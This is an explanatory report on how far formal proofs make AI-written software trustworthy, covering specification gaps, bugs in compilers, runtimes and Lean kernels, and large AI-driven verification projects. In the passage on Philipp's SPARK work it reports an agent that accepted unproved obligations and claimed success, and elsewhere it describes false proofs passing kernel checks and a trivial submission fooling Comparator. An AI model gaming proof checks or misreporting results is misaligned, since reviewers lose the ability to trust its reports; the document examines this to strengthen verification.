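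That is a fairly easy standard, because whoever wrote the test knew what the change was. Leith also made small artificial changes to the same code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Individual tests caught 53.2% of these faults in the AI-written tool, 48.0% in Django and 45.0% in Pandas. A full suite catches more than one test does, but the full suites for the AI-written tool and a part of Django of similar size still caught only 58.8% and 58.3%. By these measures the AI's tests were about as good as people's, and both missed many small faults.

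Leith's method assumes that the existing code is right, so it cannot reveal a misunderstanding built into both the code and its tests. Such a misunderstanding is more likely when one agent writes both. If the agent has misread what the user wanted, it may write a program that does the wrong thing and a test that checks for that same behaviour.

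## Whether the specification states what people want

An agent that misreads a request can write the misreading into a specification as easily as into a test, and a valid proof will not reveal it. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls this the specification gap.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in increasing order:

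for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j].

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list. The proof is valid and about one line long, because an empty list has no two positions to compare and so nothing in it is out of order.

Repairing the specification takes a few attempts. For the input 2, 1, 2, the correct output is 1, 2, 2. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list but still allows the ordered list 1, 2, 3. A program on a University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, produces this output by overwriting the list with the numbers from 1 to n. If the output must also contain the same values as the input, 1, 1, 2 still passes. Pucella (2009), in the lecture notes *Interfaces and Specifications*, fixes this by requiring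 each value to occur as many times in the output as in the input. The output must then be a rearrangement of the input, and the only ordered rearrangement of 2, 1, 2 is 1, 2, 2.

That specification is enough for plain numbers but not for records. If someone sorts a staff list by surname, two people called Smith can appear in either order. A user who had already sorted the list by first name may want to keep that order among the Smiths, which requires another condition.

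Experts also miss gaps like these. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include any shared elements.

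### What a verifier accepted

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measures how large the gap can be between a verifier accepting an AI-written program and the program doing what was asked. It separates three questions: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof is tied to a separately written specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement.

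Vempaty and colleagues began with a method, published by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny's verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues ran this with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and another 3.4% had a postcondition that used nothing from the separate specification. The remaining 1.9% had one that used a predicate (a named condition, such as "m is the largest number in the list") or a function from the specification. On two other sets of problems, the verifier accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of programs, and 2.7% and 2.3% of those had such a postcondition.

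Even without a postcondition, Dafny checks that a program finishes and that its operations are well defined. But an absolute-value function that always returned 7 would pass those checks. The programs came with example inputs and expected outputs, but Dafny's verifier assumes that such expectations hold, and the program checks them only when it runs.

Judging by the tests, most of the programs were right anyway. Of the 1,640 programs, 92.6% passed HumanEval's own tests and 77.4% passed the larger suite from EvalPlus. So at least 355 of the 1,625 programs the verifier accepted failed the larger suite. For nearly all the others, the only evidence that their answers are right comes from the tests, because the verifier had not checked those answers.

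Vempaty and colleagues warn that a proof is not necessarily vacuous when its postcondition has no tie to the specification. For a program that doubles a number x, the postcondition that the result equals 2x is complete, though it uses nothing defined elsewhere. Conversely, a postcondition that uses a predicate defined elsewhere can still be vacuous if that predicate is true of everything. Some of the 3.4% may therefore have meaningful proofs, but this caveat does not apply to the 94.7% with no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues do not blame the method, since the model probably imitated an example in the prompt that has no postcondition. They object only to summarising the results with the verifier's acceptance rate.

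Their own system, VCG, rejects any program whose postcondition is not tied to the specification. Of the programs it fully verified and translated into the language Rust, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another, a set of problems from *VeriContest* (2026). A weak specification can cause such failures. In an example from the paper, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the predicate MaxCorrect requires only that the result is not negative, so the program may return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures, and Vempaty and colleagues did not work out how many.

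Hidden tests provide little evidence about the specification when the program is correct. Vempaty and colleagues therefore checked the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had a valid proof and passed every test. They compared each precondition with the benchmark's own and tried each postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 specifications (40.7%) passed. The other 781 programs had been proved to meet specifications that did not match the problem.

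### Two swapped fields in an SSH program

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in Ada/SPARK, a language for high-integrity systems that comes with a prover. The software includes encryption routines, a secure-messaging client and a prototype of SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. The prover discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, 1,190 of them for SSH.

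When two computers open an SSH connection, each calculates the encryption keys by hashing four items, which means scrambling them into a number of fixed length. The items are a shared secret K, a hash H of the opening exchange, a letter X that is different for each key, and a session identifier. The standard requires that order, but the agent's program put X before H. The opening handshake still worked because it depends on H and not on the derived keys. Decryption failed when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a separately written and widely used program. If Philipp had tested the program only against a copy of itself, both ends would have calculated the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked.

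None of the 1,190 obligations concerned the order of the four items. For SSH, as for most of the collection, the prover had shown only that the code was free of run-time errors, such as overflow or reading outside an array. A few components, including the AES cipher, also had proofs that they compute the right result.

A fuller specification would have caught the swap only if its author had read the standard correctly. Philipp would like standards bodies to publish formal specifications alongside their prose, so that nobody has to rely on an agent's reading. He thinks this would also have prevented a fault in the agent's encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The encoder packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest size. It met every obligation and passed the official tests for that size, and only the tests for the larger sizes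 exposed the fault.

### Padding text to the right width

Hillel Wayne runs a collection of formally verified programs for leftpad, the deliberately trivial task of adding characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. A sceptical programmer ran four of them, in Java, Haskell, Lean and Rust, on six short texts. One was "résumé", which needs four hyphens to fill ten places. The Java, Haskell and Lean programs added four when the computer stored each é as a single character. But a computer can also store é as an e followed by a separate accent. The word then looks the same on screen but has eight stored characters, and the three programs added only two hyphens. The Rust program, as the programmer ran it, counted bytes and got all six texts wrong.

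A Swift program that ChatGPT had written, with no proof, got all six right, mainly because Swift counts characters as readers see them. ChatGPT's Python version made the same kind of mistake as the verified programs. The programmer had also picked the texts to cause errors.

Wayne replied in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) that the leftpad proofs are valid. He explained that they prove the length of the result is the larger of n and the length of the original text, with "length" defined by the programming language. But people who use leftpad usually want text to line up on a screen. Unaccented English text padded to that length generally does line up.

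In Wayne's account, verified code goes wrong because the proof is invalid, because the proved property is not the one people need, or because the proof rests on a false assumption. Leftpad is an example of the second problem. Machine-checked proofs are rarely invalid, though most provers have a command for accepting a statement without proof. One of Philipp's agents used such a command on obligations it could not prove and reported success, and a human reviewer caught it. An assumption is false if, for instance, someone passes an unsorted list to a binary search whose proof assumes a sorted one. Wayne admits that the boundaries between these problems are fuzzy. For example, old proofs of binary search ignored integer overflow, which can be called either a wrong property or a false assumption.

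Someone could try to prove that leftpad's output looks aligned, which is what its users want, but Wayne sees two obstacles. The proof would have to deal with Unicode, the standard for representing text, whose core specification is 1,243 pages long. It is also unclear how to express "people will perceive this as aligned" in mathematics. Five vertical bars and five capital Ms have the same number of characters but very different widths in most fonts. Fedorin thinks the difficulty is general. He argues that whether a specification fits its purpose usually depends on something outside the computer, so a better programming language will not settle it.

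### Specifications written by AI

The agents in these studies usually wrote the specification as well as the program. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Wayne reports that when beginners ask an AI for a formal specification, the properties it writes are often true by definition. In one project, the AI defined an import as permitted if the policy allows unsigned data or the data is signed. It then added a check that an import is not permitted when the policy forbids unsigned data and the data is unsigned. That check can fail only if someone has mistyped the definition. Wayne saw this problem in almost every AI-written specification he read, though an expert had obtained a much more substantial property from a model. He wrote the article in March 2026 and said it might be obsolete by June.

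Proofs, at least, have become much easier to get since then. In May 2026 the VeriContest benchmark reported that GPT-5.5, given a problem in English, wrote a correct program at the first attempt 92.18% of the time and a correct specification 48.31% of the time. Given both the specification and the program, it produced an accepted proof for only 13.95% of problems. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had reported proofs for every problem. The team turned the benchmark's 1,007 specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The earlier proofs were in Verus, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but proving is clearly no longer the obstacle for problems of this size.

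Serbanuta and colleagues started from specifications that experts had reviewed, so their result does not show how well the newer models write specifications. Those models probably do better than 48%, though the agent in SWE-Proof no longer benefited from having a specification when it had to write its own.

### Properties short enough to read

People can avoid much of this trouble by proving properties that are easy to understand, such as the absence of run-time errors. That property means the same thing for every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each one. Such a proof did not help with the swapped SSH fields, but it is valuable for software that faces the internet because it rules out bugs like Heartbleed, which let attackers read past the end of a block of memory.

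The theorem that lean-zip's decompression undoes its compression is also short, even with its limit on file size.

Another option is to prove that a program gives the same results as a simpler one. One VeriContest problem is to reverse the digits of a 32-bit integer and return 0 if the result does not fit. Serbanuta and colleagues' specification is a small program that reverses the digits using integers of unlimited size and returns 0 when the result is too large. The theorem states that the real program, which uses 32-bit arithmetic, returns the same result as the small one on every input. A reader has to check only the small program, but if it has a mistake, the real program will have the same one.

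This works best when a trusted program already exists and someone wants to translate it or make it faster. *lf-lean* reports a translation of 1,276 statements from a textbook for the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. People wrote one generator that takes each original statement and produces the theorem a faithful translation has to satisfy, so they didn't have to write a separate specification for each statement. AI agents translated 97% of the statements and proved the translations faithful without help. People spent about 15 hours on six hard statements that were blocking the rest.

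The project had to define even "equivalent" carefully. The usual definition for data types, applied to statements, requires only a way to turn any proof of one statement into a proof of the other and back. By that definition all true statements are equivalent, so "True" would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler is correct. The project therefore also required the parts of the two statements to correspond. All 1,276 theorems use this one definition, so people can realistically examine it closely, and they need to because a mistake in it could affect every translation.

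### Testing a specification

A specification can also be tested before anyone writes the program. The tester collects inputs with correct outputs, which the specification should accept, then alters the outputs to make incorrect ones, which it should reject. For the input 2, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept 1, 2, 2 and reject the empty list, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1, 2. The specification "the output is in order" accepts all four, so it fails three of the four tests. Lahiri reports that automated tests of this kind exposed the flaw in the "strong" specification, which the empty list satisfies.

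Some specifications cannot be run directly, because a phrase like "for every integer" may cover infinitely many cases. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) therefore uses the verifier to prove the expected verdict on each test case, and compiles specifications into ordinary Rust code where possible.

*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) uses small proofs as tests. One test calls a verified sorting program on 3, 1, 2 and requires a proof that the result is 1, 2, 3. The prover may use the program's postcondition but not its code. If the postcondition guaranteed only an ordered output, the proof would fail, because an empty list is ordered too. AI agents wrote such tests for 52 algorithms that other agents had already programmed and proved correct, and found gaps in eight specifications. One was for a hash table, a structure that stores items in a fixed number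 of slots. Its specification allowed an insertion to fail even when the table was not full, so a program whose insertions always failed would have met it. Another algorithm was supposed to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, but its postcondition allowed wrong answers. The agents repaired both specifications and their proofs. Swamy and Lahiri do not assume that the other 44 specifications are free of gaps, because the tests are small.

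In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They collected 7,081 programs that the Verus verifier had accepted, with specifications written by models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best. Tests with right outputs, wrong outputs and forbidden inputs rejected 23.6% of the specifications. Of those that passed every available test, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the benchmark's own specification, though some of the rest may be equivalent too. For a cleaner measurement, the researchers took specifications already proved equivalent to the benchmark's and altered them in known ways. The tests caught 334 of 415 weakened postconditions (about 80%).

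Such tests need an answer key, which can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 of the benchmark's 762 specifications, chosen because they looked suspicious, and found likely defects in 36. After they repaired one by adding a missing guarantee, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had disagreed with the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, checks a formal specification without needing a known correct one to compare against. One AI model translates the specification into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. In one case, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation described a list with its last element missing, which exposed an error in the specification. The researchers tested claimcheck on 182 Dafny specifications that did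 not match their English descriptions, even though Dafny had accepted every program. It flagged 94.5% of them, and wrongly flagged about 8% of the specifications that did match. A single model that saw both texts at once did worse on both counts, perhaps because a model that has just read "sort a list" is more likely to interpret the specification as sorting.

All these checks take the request as given, but a request can be ambiguous. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person may want 1, 2, 3, 4, and another may want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Either specification would pass every test its author thought to write, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can decide between them. A tool called TiCoder looks for an input on which its candidate programs disagree, shows the user a possible output and asks whether it is right. In a small study, 15 professional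 developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs when they used TiCoder, up from 40% without it.

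## What a proof has to take for granted

Even when a specification says exactly what its user wants and the proof is valid, the program can still fail, because the proof assumes that a lot of other software and hardware works. For a verified program on an ordinary computer, this trusted base has roughly six layers:

1. The proof checker must reject every invalid proof.
2. The formal semantics must match the real programming language.
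3. The compiler must translate the program without changing what it does.
4. The runtime, which is support code for jobs such as reserving memory, must do those jobs correctly.
5. The operating system must handle files and network messages as the proof assumes.
6. The processor must carry out its instructions as described.

People have found bugs in or close to all six.

### A binary search that failed on long lists

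Binary search looks for a value in a sorted list by checking the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Jon Bentley's 1980s book *Programming Pearls* presented a version that he had proved correct and then tested. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it contained a bug, and that the version he himself had written for Java's standard library had the same one. The fault was in the line that finds the middle position:

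`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Bentley wrote that this line computes the average of the two positions, rounded down, which is true if integers have no size limit. But if low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,500,000,000, their sum does not fit in a 32-bit integer and wraps around to −1,594,967,296, so mid becomes −797,483,648. No list has an element at a negative position, so a Java program stops with an error, and a C program may do anything.

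One repair is to write low + (high − low) / 2, which gives 1,350,000,000 in the example. The two formulas are equal in ordinary arithmetic, so a proof about unbounded integers applies to both.

The bug appears only in lists of about a billion elements or more, a size Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s. It stayed in Java's library for about nine years, until it broke someone's program. Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. But Bentley had done both, and he could hardly have tested a list that long. A proof that used 32-bit arithmetic would have failed at the faulty line, as it does for the absolute-value function. Bloch's first suggested repair for C was also wrong. It still added two signed integers, and a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves the result undefined if the sum overflows.

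### Random programs and a verified compiler

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the numbers printed. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, so nobody had to work out the right answer in advance. This works only if each program has a single right answer, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

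Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, the GCC compiler that came with one version of Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a function that compares 1 with 255, so the compiled program treated 1 as the larger number.

One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. According to Monniaux (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, the proof shows that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program does nothing undefined, the assembly code behaves as the source code specifies. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof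 to more of that stage. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent on testing, Yang and colleagues could find no wrong code from the version then in development.

Tests found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation passes, although they found bugs in that stage of every other compiler tested. CompCert optimises less than GCC can, so it had fewer chances to go wrong. But the same tests did find bugs in its unproved code, which suggests that the proof made much of the difference. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that engineers who use CompCert for a nuclear safety system strictly avoid its unproved extensions.

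Yang and colleagues also found that CompCert generated an invalid PowerPC instruction. The instruction reserves memory and takes a 16-bit number that can go no lower than −32,768, but CompCert gave it −44,432. CompCert's formal description of the processor left out this limit because the developers expected the assembler, the program that turns assembly code into machine code, to reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them, so no faulty program resulted.

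A later mistake of this kind was more dangerous. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions two pseudo-instructions that overwrote some of the processor's registers when CompCert expanded them into real instructions. The formal description omitted this, so the proof could rely on a value that was no longer there. Unlike the Pentium division bug, which was a fault in a chip, these were errors in describing a processor. Either kind of error means that the proof is about a different machine from the one that runs the program.

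### Assumptions about files and networks

A proof about a program that uses files or a network has to assume something about how the operating system responds. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code and ran it with a tool that simulated awkward but permitted behaviour by the network and file system, such as delivering a message twice.

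They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the operating system. For instance, if a Verdi server could not open its file of saved data when it restarted, it treated the file as nonexistent. But opening a file can also fail because too many others are open. The server would then run without the saved data and answer requests as if earlier changes had never happened. Chapar was designed for a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. In both cases the operating system worked as documented, and the developers' assumption about it was wrong.

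Three more bugs affected the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the prover's report. If the prover crashed, the tool missed the later crash notice and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. Mistakenly packaging a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries was enough to trigger the bug. The part of the verifier that reasons about proofs was not at fault.

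The other two bugs were in specifications. In IronFleet, the researchers switched off the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the proved code carried out the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But they give a good reason to expect fewer bugs in proved code, because it can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching one.

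The researchers did not look for bugs in operating systems, hardware or the verifiers' core, so their results do not show that those layers are safe to trust. The results do suggest testing the unproved parts of a verified system, mainly where they meet proved code. A toolkit that did only this could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, and the faulty connecting parts typically had only a few hundred lines each.

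### Fuzzing lean-zip

In April 2026, lean-zip's theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original still had its 1 GB limit. (Slides from Lean show a later version in which the caller chooses the maximum size.) That month, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes.

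The blogger removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, because an AI that knew the code was verified might give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 test files based on known attacks on zlib. The 105,823,818 runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime and a crash in lean-zip's archive reader.

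The runtime error was another overflow. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and it calculates this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to 0 after 2^64 − 1. A request for 2^64 − 1 bytes therefore reserves only 23, and the program may then write far more than that. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this flaw, so it affected other Lean programs too.

The crash came from lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. It accepted the size stated in an archive without checking it, so a 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The ordinary unzip program checks the stated size first.

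Programmers who discussed the post objected that its title was misleading. Nobody had proved the archive reader correct, and the runtime is not part of lean-zip, so neither bug contradicted a theorem. The post itself says that both bugs were in code the proofs did not cover. The post's defenders replied that people who use the library also run the archive reader and the runtime, and that an attacker can exploit either. The objection seems right about the title, which suggests that Lean accepted a false proof. But a user who hears that lean-zip is "verified" will probably assume that the proofs cover opening an archive.

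The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but the theorem explains only part of it. The theorem covers data that lean-zip has compressed, whereas fuzzers mostly supply damaged or malicious files. According to Claude's assessment, which the post quotes, the memory errors common in C were ruled out by Lean's type system, a set of rules that the language applies to all ordinary code. Many of the runs also tested archive formats that the proofs did not cover, so the total overstates how heavily the fuzzers tested the proved part.

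### A bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A user who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can usually ignore the compiler and trust the proof checker alone. But Lean proofs that use native evaluation also depend on compiled code. In native evaluation, Lean runs a long calculation as compiled code, which is faster, and adds the result as an axiom, a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof.

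In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The company's bogus Lean proof fitted in a screenshot, whereas Anthropic's genuine one has 13 million lines. Lean's editor still displayed the blue check marks that normally mean a theorem is proved.

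The company had found the underlying flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method. A library function for extracting part of a text could give one answer under its logical definition and another when compiled. Ordinary reasoning proved the first answer, and native evaluation added the second as an axiom, which created a contradiction from which any statement could be proved.

The kernel correctly checked that every step of the proof followed from the axioms, but one axiom was false. Other kernels could not have found the error by repeating the calculation, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. According to Lean's manual, external checkers cannot check such proofs at all.

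Lean prints a proof's axioms on request, and this list exposes the problem. For the bogus proof, it contained the three standard axioms and a fourth from native evaluation, so a checking tool that allows only the standard three would reject the proof. The blue check marks would mislead only people who looked no further, but there are presumably plenty of them. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the flaw about three hours after the report, and the disagreement between the two answers five days after the report.

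### A false disproof that two kernels accepted

Two months earlier, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a flaw in Lean's official kernel. The conjecture says that any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. The kernel accepted the false proof, as did a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, a separately written kernel.

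The two kernels had unrelated bugs, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The official kernel skipped a check on one part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but its old version wrongly accepted what the disproof had put there. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week and had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

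This was the weakness in the argument that an AI's bad proofs do no harm. A second checker guards well against random hardware faults, but a person or an AI searching for a bad proof that both checkers accept needs only one bug in each kernel and a way to exploit both bugs in the same proof. The second kernel still makes this harder, because one bug is no longer enough.

AI is also finding such bugs faster. A week before the Collatz case was fixed, Lean's developers repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, so people who checked proofs separately were safe. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had bugs that let false proofs through.

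A small kernel limits how much code can contain such a bug, but even a few thousand lines can contain a mistake, so Lean now comes with five kernels. Two of them are verified, although some checker also had to accept the proofs used to verify them.

The five kernels are not fully independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean, one of them, derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. It shared the one in the Collatz case. But separately written programs can share mistakes less often than Knight and Leveson's did. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program, and they suggest this is because compilers differ so much internally.

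People also test the kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena runs each one on a collection of valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Confidence in a proof therefore depends partly on test results for the program that checked it.

### Comparing the proved statement with the intended one

Even a perfect kernel can accept a proof whose statement does not mean what it appears to mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because 1 × 0 is 0. Lean's ordinary checks accepted it, and Lean still printed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

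Lean's *Comparator* guards against this. The person who wants a proof writes a file containing the intended statement without a proof. Someone else, or an AI, supplies a second file with the statement and a proof. The tool compares the two statements, including every definition they depend on, so it would catch a changed plus sign. It also rejects any axiom the first file's author has not allowed, and passes the proof to the kernel, or to several kernels. It builds the second file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer. Lean's manual recommends the tool for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

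The tool has its own trusted base, which includes the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. It did not protect against the kernel bug in the Collatz case unless its user also ran an up-to-date independent kernel. It checks theorems but not running programs, so it would have accepted lean-zip's theorem without revealing the overflow in the runtime.

It also depends on the person who writes the first file. Suppose someone wants to know whether a conjecture is true, and asks for an answer and a proof that the conjecture holds exactly when the answer does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could submit the conjecture itself. The proof is then trivial, because every statement is equivalent to itself, and the tool accepts the submission. According to the tool's documentation, a further verifier, possibly a human, must therefore always check answers of this kind.

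## Whether proofs can cover ordinary software

Very little of the software on an ordinary computer has ever had any property proved. The usual explanation was that proofs took too much work to write. Both sides of the debate over whether proofs can cover ordinary software often cited the operating-system kernel seL4, some because it has a proof and others because of how much work that proof took.

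### The price of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what memory each program may use and passes messages between programs. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that the C code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel. The specification describes how the kernel moves from one state to the next but leaves out details such as how the code arranges its tables in memory. The proof shows that whatever the C code does, the specification allows. This method is called refinement. If the specification never lets one program write to another's memory without permission, the C code never does either. The theorem also implies that the kernel never crashes, but it promises far more than that.

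The proof assumes correct hardware and a correct compiler, according to Lin (2026) in *Paper Notes*. The research group Trustworthy Systems reports that it covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, and left out the code that starts the machine and another 600 lines in assembly language. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of C it covered.

NICTA (2009), the Australian institute that ran the project, reported in slides that the total effort was 25 person-years. Twelve went into the kernel's proof and ten into tools and theories that other projects could reuse, while writing the first C version took two weeks. The proof cost $6 million, which NICTA thought was cheaper than a conventional certification to a high security standard. It estimated that a second proof of this kind would take six person-years, compared with four to six for building such a kernel without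 one. Few companies would pay that much to verify an ordinary program such as a photo viewer.

Testing had found 16 bugs in the kernel. The proof effort found another 160 in the C code and about 300 in the design and the specification. The comparison is unfair to testing, because debugging and testing took only two months and more testing would have found more bugs. Still, the tested code contained at least ten times as many faults as the tests had found. The 150 or so mistakes found in the specification are somewhat encouraging, because a wrong specification often disagrees with the code, and attempting a proof exposes the disagreement.

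### From a fuzz test to a statement about every input

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on open-source libraries. To fuzz a library, someone first has to write a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to one of the library's functions. A harness for an image reader, for example, treats the bytes as a picture file.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented joint work with the company Theorem that turned such tests into theorems. A harness already settles most of what a specification needs, namely what counts as an input and what counts as a failure. The remaining step is to replace "the strings that the fuzzer generated" with "every string":

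for every input of less than 64 MB, the harness exits normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers write into their own code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a negligible share.

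Claude's proofs for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, 900 times the length of seL4's proof. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

Many of the proof attempts failed at first because the statement being proved was false. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One error, a buffer overflow, could make libexpat, a library for reading XML files, write past the end of a block of memory. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

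The theorems cover less than "123 verified libraries" suggests. There are about two harnesses per library, and the theorems don't cover functions that no harness calls. They also rely on mathematical models of Linux and of a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. An input of 64 MB or more may still crash the program.

The no-crash property itself leaves out even more. Anthropic introduced the work by saying that people need ways to prove code "free of bugs", but a program that lets the wrong person log in or adds up an invoice incorrectly can exit normally. Six weeks later, the company published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), about software that breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for, and a no-crash theorem defines failure the same way. To catch them, someone has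 to state the rule, as someone already had for one program in the October project. OpenNET says Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format.

### Signal's encryption code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind tried to prove harder properties of libsignal, the library that handles encryption for the messaging app Signal. Cryptographers often prove that a protocol is secure, but such a proof applies to the messages as a paper describes them. A program can depart from the paper without anyone noticing, as Philipp's SSH program did when it hashed two items in the wrong order. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) set out to make the security theorem apply to the unmodified code.

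A person and an AI agent first wrote the specification in Lean, and a person approved it. The researchers also needed a formal semantics of AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of ARM processors, to define what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The paper reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the length of the proofs as "over three million" lines, perhaps because of a different counting method.

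The theorems cover the exchange that sets up a conversation between two people and the repeated replacement of their keys afterwards. One property they establish is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes private again after such a theft once both people have replaced their keys.

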